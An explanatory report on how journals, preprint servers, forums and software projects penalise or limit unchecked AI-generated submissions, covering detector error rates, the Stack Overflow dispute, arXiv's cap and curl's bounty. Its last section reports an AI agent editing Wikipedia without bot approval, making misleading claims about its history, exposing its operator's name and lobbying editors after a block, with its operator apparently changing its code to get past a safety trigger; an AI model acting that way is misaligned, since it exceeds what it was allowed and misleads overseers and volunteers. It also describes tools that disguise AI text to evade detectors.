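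The 8,651 matches were only about a fifth of the new site's users, even though the site let people reserve their old Reddit names. Someone avoiding a ban has a strong reason to choose a new name, so a similar study would find even fewer banned contributors.

### What crime research found

Criminologists have asked for decades whether burglars go next door when a house gets better locks. A review of 102 evaluations of such measures found 574 observations that could show displacement. Crime appeared to move in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or for targets that the measure didn't cover. These are shares of observations, so they don't mean that a quarter of all crime moved. Where crime appeared to move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction where the measure applied. Reviews of police work in crime hotspots reached similar conclusions.

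One explanation is that offenders have to find new targets, and many don't bother. In one set of interviews, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Offenders may also overestimate how widely a measure applies. Similarly, a contributor who hears about Ghostty's public list might become more careful in projects that don't use it.

Most of this research was on movement to nearby places over short periods. Criminologists know much less about offenders who change their methods or switch to another type of crime. Those are the closest parallels to concealing AI use and to submitting bug reports instead of patches, so the reassuring results don't cover two of the most important ways that AI output could move.

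### Why careless work may move more easily

The communities that left Reddit needed leaders, a new website and enough members to make it worth visiting, but a careless submitter can move without any of these. Sending the same paper to another journal may take an hour, and an AI agent can find another thousand repositories without the effort a burglar puts into learning a new neighbourhood.

The motives differ too. Members of a hate forum want like-minded company, which they lose if they move and the others don't follow. People who submit unverified output often want a publication or a merged patch, which a different journal or project can provide. But they need someone to accept the work, so a private website is a poor substitute for a journal. Displacement should therefore depend heavily on how many venues of similar standing remain open to them.

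Reddit also closed forums and let most of their members stay on the site, whereas a strike regime keeps the venue open and removes the person. Former members of the closed forums moved to others where hostility was less welcome, and adjusted their behaviour. Someone who doesn't know how to test code won't learn by moving to a politer project, but they might learn from one that automatically runs tests on every patch and shows them the failures.

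### How to tell displacement from deterrence

A fall in visible faults at a venue could have several causes. Only a move to another venue should increase faults elsewhere, so distinguishing between the other causes requires more evidence from the original venue.

| Explanation | Other evidence at the venue | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People check their work | Faults that are hard to see also fall | No increase |
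| They go to another venue | Fewer submissions from the people at risk of a penalty | The same people or texts appear there |
| They use new accounts or other people | More first-time submitters, with similar faults | No increase |
| They change the form | More careless bug reports or comments | No increase |
| They conceal the signs | Faults that are hard to see stay as common | No increase |

For papers, a suitable hidden fault is a real reference that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Suppose invented references fall by half after a penalty. If unsupportive references fall by a similar amount, authors are probably reading their sources, but if the number of unsupportive references stays level, authors have probably just removed the invented ones.

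Counts from other venues can mislead because the estimate of how much output moved depends heavily on the background trend. Suppose a project's careless pull requests fall from 100 to 60 a month after it starts banning people, while the total at similar projects without bans rises from 200 to 215. It looks as if 15 of the missing 40 moved, or 38%. But if careless pull requests at projects in unrelated fields rose 5% over the same months, the expected counts without the ban are 105 and 210, so the ban removed 45 and only 5 of them moved, or 11%. If they fell 5% instead, the expected counts are 95 and 190, so the ban removed 35 and 25 of them moved, or 71%.

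If penalised output moved to a thousand other projects, even a large shift would not show up in each project's totals. Tracking individual people and texts is more reliable than comparing totals, but it misses anyone who changes both their name and their work.

### When a partial move is a gain, and when it does harm

If 100 careless submissions disappear from one venue and 40 turn up at another, reviewers as a group have 60 fewer to read. That is a clear gain if the second venue checks submissions as carefully as the first. It is also a gain if people post the work in their own repositories instead, where nobody has to review it and few people will rely on it.

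A ban can increase the number of bad publications if papers move to a venue that is less able to check them. Suppose a strict journal catches 90% of careless papers and a weak one catches 30%. Without a ban, 10 of 100 careless papers get through at the strict journal. If a ban stops 60 of them from being submitted anywhere and the other 40 go to the weak journal, 28 get through, nearly three times as many. On these figures, the ban reduces bad publications only if fewer than about 14% of the papers move. A weak journal may have fewer readers, which would offset some of the harm.

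Small software projects are in a similar position to the weak journal. A large project that bans careless contributors may have paid staff and extensive automated tests, while the next project those contributors try may have one volunteer and a program that thousands of others depend on. The large project would count the ban as a success, and the volunteer could not tell where the extra patches came from.

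## How often would the wrong person be punished?

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still flag many innocent people, because most of the submissions it examines come from people who checked their work. Suppose a venue receives 10,000 submissions from different people, 5% of whom did not check their work. A detector catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500. That makes 400 correct flags and 190 false ones, so about a third of the people it flags did nothing wrong.

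The share depends heavily on how common unverified work is:

| Unverified share of submissions | Correct flags | False flags | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 71% |
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 32% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 160 | 9% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 | 2% |

A penalty that deters unverified work also makes each flag less reliable. If a ban cut unverified work from 5% to 1% of submissions, there would be far fewer correct flags but about as many false ones, so most flagged people would now be innocent.

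### Why a third flag may prove nothing new

Banning people only after several flags would rarely punish a careful person if the detector's mistakes were independent. Suppose each of the 10,000 people submits three pieces of work, and the venue bans anyone with three flags. The detector would flag all three pieces for 256 of the 500 careless people. A careful person's chance of three false flags would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million, so the venue would probably ban no innocent person.

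But a detector that reacts to someone's style will probably react to it again. If it always flags the same 2% of careful writers, the venue bans 190 innocent people along with the 256 careless ones. Innocent people then make up 43% of those banned, a larger share than after a single flag. The earlier estimate that careless people are ninety times as likely as careful ones to get a third strike also assumed independent mistakes, so it suits occasional broken references much better than writing style.

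A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Stack Exchange (2023), the company that runs the programming site Stack Overflow, found that detectors wrongly flagged 32% of posts written before ChatGPT. Requiring two detectors to agree still left about 12% wrongly flagged.

### What different signs prove

| Sign | What it proves | How a careful person could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
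| A reference to a work that does not exist | Nobody checked that entry properly | The work exists, but a database lacks it or describes it wrongly |
| A leftover chatbot remark | Someone pasted AI text without reading that passage | They quoted the remark on purpose |
| Failing tests | The code fails in the project's test setup | The test is unreliable, or the author's computer is set up differently |
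| Writing style | At most, that AI may have produced the wording | They write that way, or they used AI and checked the result |
| A new or very active account | Nothing about the work | They are new, or they work quickly |

Even a perfect detector of AI text would identify unverified work poorly, because it can't tell whether the submitter checked the text. Suppose a venue receives 10,000 submissions, of which 5% are unchecked AI output and another 20% are AI output that the submitter checked properly. The detector would flag 2,500 submissions, and in 2,000 of them, or 80%, the submitter did what the venue asked. Maintainers who close a pull request only because it looks AI-generated have the same problem, even if they always recognize AI output correctly.

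References provide better evidence, but automatic checks of them also make mistakes. The computing-education audit *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the records of the publisher, ACM. The most common explanation, in 229 cases, was an error in ACM's data. The reference was correct in the printed paper, but the database had dropped an "et al." or garbled a name.

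The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* classified 939 citations as untraceable. Its author later checked the papers' source files and found that none of the 939 was a fabricated reference. The new audit did find 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, and the first version had missed all 13. Nine of them combined details of real works with invented authors. Two of those nine had the correct identifier, so looking it up would have seemed to confirm the reference.

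An author can usually disprove a false alarm about a reference by producing the cited work, but someone accused because of their writing style has no equally simple evidence to offer.

### How accurate detectors are now

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that people wrote without AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them on 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, novels and reviews. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 2.4%, depending on the detector and the type of text, and were highest for short reviews. An older open-source detector had rates of 31% to 78%. Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold to the passages in the test, so a venue might see more errors.

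*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports an even lower rate of false flags for the commercial detector Pangram 4. It flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open model flagged 1,593. At Pangram's rate, the example above would produce about one false flag instead of 190.

People who use AI only to polish their writing are at much greater risk. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model had lightly edited those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Once tools that disguise AI text had altered the rewrites the detectors had previously identified, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram could still detect text disguised by one such tool, so the result may depend on which tool people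 use. But a venue that relied on these detectors could punish people who use AI lightly and openly while missing those who hide it.

The risk of punishing the wrong person also depends on how a venue interprets the detector's result. GPTZero labels text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and gives a confidence level. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), its false-positive rate is very low for the "AI" label but about ten times higher if "mixed" and low-confidence results are also counted as AI.

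Concern about non-native English writers goes back to a 2023 study, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces. Detectors at the time misclassified as AI-generated more than half of the essays non-native speakers wrote for an English test, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native essays after ChatGPT improved their vocabulary, so using AI could help these writers avoid a false accusation.

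Newer evidence suggests that the rate of false accusations against non-native speakers varies widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. One detector flagged almost none of the manuscripts, another flagged a quarter, and another flagged all of them. The study had no native speakers for comparison and did not test the leading commercial products. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant difference in its false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Many bug reports and forum answers are shorter than that. The same paper notes anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for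 AI output.

Human judges are not a reliable substitute. Liam Dugan, who studies AI text at the University of Pennsylvania, told WHYY in *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that most studies find people are quite bad at spotting it, though some experts are fairly accurate.

### The Stack Overflow dispute

Stack Overflow is the best-documented case of a venue arguing over how many people it had punished by mistake. Its volunteer moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, less than a week after the tool's release. Thousands of these answers had been posted, and many had to be read closely by someone who knew the subject before it was clear that they were wrong, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*. Under Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2022), moderators would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the post was otherwise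 acceptable, so people who had checked their answers could still be sanctioned.

The company let moderators suspend people for 30 days on a first offence. Before the ban, about 0.4% of people who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within the next three weeks. After the ban, the figure rose to 6.6%.

On 29 May 2023, the company privately ordered moderators to stop using detectors as evidence and to stop suspending people on a hunch. Moderators now needed a freely given admission, and obvious chatbot remarks left in a post counted as one. The company also reported that people in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict, and people in the United States 0.6 times as many. It blamed detector bias against non-native speakers. But one user pointed out that people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more.

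The company's public explanation the next day was milder. According to DevClass, it described a very strict standard of evidence, but moderators said their private instructions, which they were not allowed to publish, were very different. Moderators also denied relying on detectors. Because few people admit to using AI, the order effectively ended enforcement of the ban, though moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting bad answers.

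Moderators went on strike on 5 June. The company said 22% of all moderators took part, and it told IT Brew that people with original questions and answers had been "summarily suspended" (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). For *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), Wu, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 14 people and analysed 2,070 messages about the strike. They found that it also grew out of years of resentment over decisions the company had made without its volunteers.

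#### Were most of the suspensions mistaken?

Later in June, the company made its case in a post by Philippe Beaudette, *GPT on the platform*. Stack Overflow saves a draft whenever someone pauses while typing, so a person who pastes in a finished answer leaves few drafts. The company used the number of drafts to estimate that people posted 70 to 100 AI answers a week. But if everyone moderators suspended had posted three AI answers, there would have been at least 330 a week, so the company inferred that many suspensions were mistaken.

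The inference depends on that assumption. At three answers each, 330 answers a week would come from about 110 people. If each person had posted one AI answer and written the other two, there would be 110 AI answers, which is close to the company's estimate. The count would also have missed people who edited the AI text on the site, because they would have left more drafts. The company conceded that the share of mistakes might be small and that it could not identify individual ones.

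Its evidence from appeals was more troubling. Staff often couldn't verify a moderator's reason for suspending someone for AI use, though they almost always could for other suspensions. An innocent person therefore had little chance of proving their innocence, though this doesn't show that the people suspended for AI use were innocent.

#### The settlement and the moderators' test

The two sides reached an agreement in August 2023. Moderators could again act on AI posts if they had one strong sign or several weak ones, and they would start with a warning. They did not have to file their reasons, but had to be able to give them if staff asked. Stack Exchange withdrew the May order, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. The list of signs stayed secret at the moderators' request, to make evasion harder. The ban itself was still in force in July 2026.

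*Moderator-run AI detection accuracy experiment results* reports a test of how well people could tell AI posts from human ones. On a mock site, 33 volunteers, 11 of them current moderators, judged up to 40 posts each. They could see the question, the timing and the author's other posts. Their accuracy was 92% on human posts and 74% on AI posts.

In a reply, another user counted only the moderators' confident judgements, since moderators would be unlikely to act on less confident ones. Moderators confidently misjudged about 2.2% of human posts and caught 33% of AI posts. If they judged 10,000 random posts, 5% of them written by AI, they would make 165 correct accusations and 209 false ones. But moderators mostly look at posts that somebody has already reported. If half of those came from AI, only 6% of the accusations would be false. The 2.2% is uncertain because it comes from five mistakes,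 and the AI posts came from 2023 models.

### What mistakes cost newcomers

A false accusation is harder for a newcomer to overcome. An established contributor can point to years of similar writing, and reviewers who know them may give them the benefit of the doubt. A newcomer has no earlier work to point to and may have no reason to stay and argue.

Wikipedia lost well-meaning newcomers after it became stricter with everyone. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues studied why the number of active editors had fallen since 2007. Wikipedia had responded to rapid growth with stricter quality control and semi-automated tools for rejecting edits. These newcomers became more likely to have their early edits rejected, and those whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay. The study can't rule out every other cause, but ordinary rejections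 appear to have been enough to drive newcomers away, even without bans.

Software projects show a similar pattern. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) cites a survey of people whose pull requests were not accepted. About 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. The paper also cites a finding that casual contributors were nearly half of all contributors to popular projects but made only 1.7% of the changes. A project that drives them away loses little code at first, but it loses more later if fewer of them become maintainers.

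Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests. When judging newcomers, respondents put more weight on how they took part in the current review than on their profile. Participation is a fairer test, because a beginner can explain a patch and answer questions on their first day but can't produce a long record. However, it takes reviewers' time, and a contributor can paste the questions into a model.

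At Stack Overflow, the number of people posting three or more answers a week fell by 42% in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the company suspected that wrongful suspensions were partly responsible. However, the number of questions was also falling, and some users said this was why they wrote fewer answers.

### What fair procedure adds, and what it costs

**Notice** is the easiest protection to provide. Stack Overflow moderators' data indicated that many of the people they had warned or suspended did not know about the ban, so the company agreed to show a warning to anyone who pasted text into the answer box. Software can also notify people after a suspected violation. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, the manager of a small forum describes an AI agent that scans new members' topics, flags suspected AI text and politely explains why. Moderating by hand had taken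 too much time and led to unpleasant arguments.

Giving reasons for a penalty lets someone else check the decision. When the Stack Exchange settlement required moderators to have reasons ready, one user worried about the record-keeping. A moderator replied that the evidence was usually in the post itself, which staff could still see after deletion. Secret criteria weaken this protection because the accused person can't answer a charge they haven't seen. A venue can give reasons without revealing its detection methods if it penalises only faults it can safely disclose, for example by telling someone which of their references doesn't exist.

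An appeal can correct a mistake only if the punished person files one. In the opening example, suppose that half of the 590 flagged people appeal, each appeal takes a volunteer 20 minutes, and 90% of the innocent people who appeal succeed. The appeals take about 98 hours, and around 105 of the 190 innocent people stay punished, mostly because they never appealed. If a volunteer instead spends 10 minutes checking every flag before anyone is punished, and also clears 90% of the innocent people, the checks take the same 98 hours but only 19 innocent people are punished. Checking first is therefore better when the penalty is heavy. When the penalty is only a closed pull request, a short explanation and a chance to resubmit may be enough.

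Staff who hear appeals must also be willing to question the original decision. Before the settlement, Stack Exchange's internal guidance discouraged staff from asking moderators to justify their actions, and staff upheld those actions by default. Moderators had been sending people to staff because they believed staff would investigate.

A venue can reduce this work by producing fewer false flags. Jabarian and Imas suggest choosing the highest acceptable false-positive rate first, then setting the detector's threshold to meet it. Stack Exchange said it would need a rate below 1 in 50, and estimated that even this would have meant about 150 wrongful suspensions on Stack Overflow in six months. With a limit of 1 in 200, the opening example would have about 48 false flags instead of 190. But the stricter threshold would miss more unverified work, unless the detector was very good.

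Letting strikes expire stops occasional false flags from adding up to a ban for careful people who submit often. It helps much less when someone's normal style sets off the detector, because new flags replace the expired ones. In that case, the venue needs to record that a reviewer cleared the person, so that the next volunteer doesn't treat the same style as new evidence.

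## Do limits on everyone work better than penalties?

A venue can also limit everyone's submissions or set conditions on them without finding anyone at fault. This can reduce reviewers' work in cases where strikes can't, as when a thin paper breaks no rule. But it slows down careful people, and no published study seems to have compared such limits with penalties at the same venue. The main options are to cap the number of submissions, make people qualify before they submit, remove the reward for submitting, or ask for proof that they did the work.

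### arXiv's cap on submissions

On 1 October 2026, less than five months after announcing its one-year ban for unchecked AI output, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit because moderators still have to deal with them. Papers that authors withdraw before arXiv announces them don't count.

According to Boboris, submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Moderators used to limit unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich says a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

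Strikes can't solve most of this problem. arXiv complains of thin, narrow papers and of authors who split one study into several. Such papers may have real references and no leftover chatbot remarks, so there is no incontrovertible evidence of carelessness.

A cap can also give authors a reason to check their work. Suppose writing another paper with AI takes as long as checking one, and arXiv accepts 60% of unchecked papers and 90% of checked ones. Without a cap, an author gains an average of 0.6 accepted papers by writing another and only 0.3 by checking one, so they keep writing. With a cap of two papers a month, an author who has two ready can't submit a third, so checking becomes the better use of their time. This works only if moderators reject unchecked papers more often than checked ones.

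In October 2026, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but submissions might have risen faster without the cap. In 2024, they rose from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October, and a similar percentage rise in 2026 would have brought October's total to about 47,000. But one earlier year is a poor guide to what would have happened without the cap, and the totals don't measure whether the papers got any better.

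The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Five co-authors could post ten papers a month this way, while someone who works alone can post only two.

arXiv's ban partly makes up for this weakness because it covers every author who agreed to be listed. A group that takes turns submitting can avoid the cap, but one invented reference could still get all of them suspended.

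A cap works less well with a rule that requires several strikes before a ban. Someone limited to two papers a month can submit 24 a year. If they never check their work and each submission has a 3% risk of a strike, they have a 52% chance of at least one strike in a year but only a 3% chance of three. If strikes expired after a year, a three-strike rule would rarely lead to a ban.

### Does the cap punish productive researchers?

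Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints, argues that the cap hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, or anyone with a conference deadline. Avasthi also objects that a moderator's mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance, which may discourage people from submitting unusual work.

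Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors causes the problem, arXiv should act against those authors. The cap also covered every subject, although submissions in arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years while total submissions had doubled.

arXiv's reply is that the cap is a stopgap. Boboris writes that it gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and work out what good practice looks like for authors who use advanced AI. Avasthi points out that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the cap but hasn't said what would have to happen before it lifts it.

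For most honest authors, the limit means a delay. Someone with five finished papers and no co-author who could submit some of them can post two in the first month, two in the second and the last in the third. The delay matters most in fast-moving fields, where a rival may publish first. Only people who regularly write more than 24 papers a year would have a growing backlog.

arXiv could avoid these delays by acting only against authors who cause the problem, but it would have to decide whose papers are worthless and defend each decision. It already reserves the right to ask particular authors to submit less often. As a compromise, arXiv could raise the cap for people with a good record, though that would favour established authors over newcomers.

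### Caps on grant applications and pull requests

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had a similar cap on grant applications since September 2025. Each principal investigator, the scientist responsible for a project, may submit up to six a year. NIH had found that AI tools let some investigators submit more than 40 in a single round. Relatively few investigators had been submitting more than six a year, so the cap affects only a small group.

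NIH's cap is harder to evade than arXiv's because an application counts against every principal investigator it names, so a group can't get around it just by having someone else submit. The group could name a different colleague to lead each project, but that colleague would be formally responsible for the grant. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, and it can suspend or end a grant if it discovers the violation later.

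Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects limit how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. The faster maintainers review patches, the more a contributor can send. But a rejected pull request also frees a place. If maintainers close each bad one after six and a half hours, the median in Raskin and colleagues' data, someone with a limit of one could still send three or four a day. arXiv avoids this problem by counting rejected papers toward its limit.

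The limit would help most against someone who opens dozens of pull requests in one project. It would do little about the typical account in Raskin and colleagues' data, which had only one flagged pull request. It also wouldn't stop an AI agent from opening one pull request in each of a thousand projects, or a person from using several accounts. The limit would hinder outside contributors who work on several patches at once.

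In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 30 of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules involved controlling the volume or order of AI-written pull requests. One respondent wanted a soft limit on how many such pull requests a contributor could have open. Limiting all pull requests avoids the incentive to hide AI use that comes with limiting only AI-written ones.

### Making people qualify first

Ghostty, the terminal program with a public denouncement list, also requires newcomers to get a maintainer's approval before they open a pull request. To get it, they post a short request explaining in their own words what they want to change and why. The project automatically closes pull requests from anyone without approval.

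Requiring contributors to get approval before they submit a patch saves maintainers time because they can read a short request much faster than they can review a patch. It also lets them turn down an unwanted feature before anyone has built it. But someone with a one-line fix now has to ask permission and wait, and some will give up. People can also have a model write the request. Approval is based on what someone plans to do, so it is weak evidence that they will test their code.

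Vouching makes bans more effective because a banned person who opens a new account has to get approval again. It helps more when approval is harder to get. In the earlier example, the threat of a ban made a two-hour check worthwhile only if returning took at least 67 hours. A request that takes ten minutes to write therefore adds very little deterrence, unless maintainers refuse most people they don't know.

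arXiv tightened its own entry rules in January 2026. As Gault reports, an academic email address used to be enough for a new author, who now needs an endorsement from an existing one. This is hardest for people without contacts in their field. A careless author can get around it by finding a co-author who may already submit, and an endorser may approve someone as a favour. Endorsements support the cap, however, because a paper mill can't keep adding new submitters unless somebody endorses them.

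#### The rule on review papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review. Review papers summarise existing research, and position papers argue for a view. According to The Decoder, arXiv will probably reject those submitted without proof of acceptance. arXiv said that models had made review and position papers easy to mass-produce and that many were little more than annotated bibliographies.

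arXiv published no data to support the rule. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested its reasoning on the titles and abstracts of papers from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to pick out review and position papers, then estimated how many of each kind were AI-generated. One method relied on how often certain adjectives appeared, and the other was the detector Pangram.

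| Computer science papers, 2025 | Review and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, adjective method | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| AI-generated, Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |

arXiv was therefore right that AI text was more common in review papers. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and they included almost six times as many AI-generated ones. Even a perfectly enforced rule would have kept out only about one in seven AI-generated papers. By either method, most of the review papers it covered were not AI-generated.

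The burden also varies greatly between subjects. Review and position papers made up 49% of papers in Computers and Society but only 2% in Computer Vision. The rule may make scholars who study the social effects of technology wait for a journal's decision before posting an ordinary paper, but it will hardly affect engineers who work on image recognition.

The study doesn't settle whether the rule was a mistake. Detecting AI text in an abstract doesn't show whether the author checked the paper, and arXiv was also concerned about quality and moderators' time, which Elazar and Antoniak did not measure. The rule has a practical advantage because moderators only have to identify the type of paper. Two researchers who independently classified 200 papers usually agreed. However, authors can try to evade the rule by adding a small experiment to a review.

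The rule reduces the number of papers arXiv has to handle, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the references, since most hallucinated citations survive peer review.

### Removing the reward at curl

Curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne in April 2019. This bug bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In the earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did.

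Stenberg tried other measures first. According to LWN, he added a form for reporters to say whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, then moved them back on 1 March because GitHub's tools didn't suit the team. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg writes that slop is no longer a problem, but that reports are arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15% to 16% of reports are confirmed vulnerabilities, and nearly every report now shows signs of AI assistance.

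For every 100 reports in 2025, curl would now get about 200. At 1.5 person-hours each, the time spent checking them would rise from 150 to 300 hours. The number of real vulnerabilities would rise from fewer than 5 to about 31, so the team would spend about 10 hours checking reports for each one it found, instead of at least 30. The checking would be much more useful, but it would take more time in total, and the team would also have to fix the vulnerabilities.

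Ending the bounty may have driven away people who sent guesses in the hope of being paid. Stenberg suspected that payment was a large part of the problem. But payment alone can't explain the sharp rise in reports to curl, because HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly over the same period.

AI tools also improved during the same months. In Stenberg's poll, people from dozens of projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same trend towards more and better reports. Curl's reports might therefore have improved even if the bounty had continued. A good test would need data on how many reports were real at similar projects that kept paying bounties.

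The change cost honest researchers money. Confirmed vulnerabilities had paid an average of at least $1,150 each, so some researchers lost a useful income and may now prefer to examine software whose owners still pay. Still, enough researchers kept reporting to curl, or started to, that Stenberg announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in the release planned for 14 October 2026.

People can still seek recognition, because a confirmed vulnerability gets a public identifier and looks good on a CV. Curl also continued to ban people who sent slop. A ban now takes less away from them because they have no reward to lose, but they also have less reason to come back.

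Some people suggested that curl charge for reports instead. Stenberg thought that would be worse than dropping the bounty, because international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. He didn't rule out a fee in the future.

Ending the bounty didn't protect curl's maintainers from overload. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) reports that curl closed its channels for security reports to everyone from 1 July to 3 August. The closure gave the maintainers a rest but risked leaving a serious vulnerability unreported for up to five weeks.

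### Asking for proof

A project can accept any number of submissions but refuse to review them until the contributor shows that they have done some of the work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% of the 239 respondents wanted AI-written pull requests to pass automated tests before they started a detailed review. Respondents could choose several answers, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of the change, while 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria regardless of who or what had written the code.

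When a change was meant to tidy up code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% of the reviewers surveyed were likely to accept a person's version without further explanation if it passed the tests, but only 19.7% were likely to accept an AI-written one. The wording and order of the questions may explain part of that gap. Still, reviewers have good reason to be cautious, because tests can miss a change in behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

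Respondents wanted evidence that suited the change. They suggested screenshots for a new interface, measurements for code meant to run faster, and a trial run and an undo plan for a database change. For a bug fix, a contributor could supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

The best evidence is easy for a careful person to provide, hard to fake and quick for a reviewer to check. A test for a bug fix does well on all three, because the project can run it on the code with and without the fix. A screenshot is weaker because an AI agent can take a real one without anyone understanding the code, and an image model can make a fake one.

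These requirements don't depend on reputation, though they take newcomers extra time and some may need help setting up the software. In the survey, 81.2% of respondents said that good testing evidence would strongly influence how credible they found a newcomer's AI-written pull request. A project can tell newcomers what is missing and reopen the pull request once they supply it, so they can still contribute after an honest mistake, with some delay.

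The survey records what reviewers say they do and want, but it doesn't show that projects with these rules get fewer bad submissions. Respondents also chose to take part, and many came from projects where AI agents were already active, so they may be more familiar with AI-written code than other reviewers.

Requiring proof also makes some violations more serious. Someone who submits an untested patch may have misunderstood what the project expected, but someone who submits made-up test results has misled the maintainers about a specific fact. A project could reasonably close a pull request for missing evidence and ban the submitter for false evidence.

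With automatic reference checks at submission, the venue produces the evidence itself. The checks catch the simplest faults before moderators see them, and a software mistake takes careful authors only a few minutes to deal with. But careless authors can evade the checks by swapping in real references they haven't read.

Such a check also removes evidence that arXiv needs for a ban, because an author can correct an invented reference before anybody sees the paper. arXiv could keep the first version and count it as a strike. That would give authors a reason to run their own checker first, but it would also punish some of them for a draft that harmed nobody. It would be fairer to record the first failure without a penalty and look more closely at the other work of authors who fail repeatedly.

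These checks are also hard to build. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but that testing and deploying them takes a lot of work. Each tool is useful only for a short time because AI models change and users adapt. A cap on submissions needs much less maintenance, which helps explain why arXiv introduced one while it works on better tools.

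## Who can be sanctioned when an AI agent submits the work?

When an AI agent submits unverified work, a venue can usually sanction only the account the agent used. The operator could have supervised the agent but may be unknown, and the companies behind the agent software and the model lose almost nothing when a venue blocks one account. Wikipedia and the software library matplotlib faced this problem in early 2026.

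### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of them as competent enough to pass a casual review. Volunteers who check new articles recognised AI writing and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent. It used Anthropic's model Claude and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own.

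The agent promised on its user page to verify everything it added. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent claimed to look up its citations in databases such as Crossref, which can show only that a source exists.

Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's ban on AI text later that month, blocked the TomWikiAssist account for running a bot without approval. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, called the block fair but objected to editors' subsequent questions about who ran the account and whether that person had told it to edit Wikipedia. According to the post, the operator had set a general direction, had not reviewed the edits, and learned about them the same way the editors did.

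One editor twice posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude-based systems. The agent stopped replying after the first post but not after the second, and the editor found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent then posted a complaint that cited Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to file it formally. It had also volunteered its operator's full name. An administrator responded by removing its access to its own talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit.

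The agent's posts are not reliable evidence about the dispute. *The Interrogation* leaves out the complaint. In another passage, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the agent claims it had been "editing for weeks", but its account was only a few days old when volunteers flagged it. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial software company, said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the posts don't show that the agent reacted to a penalty of its own accord.

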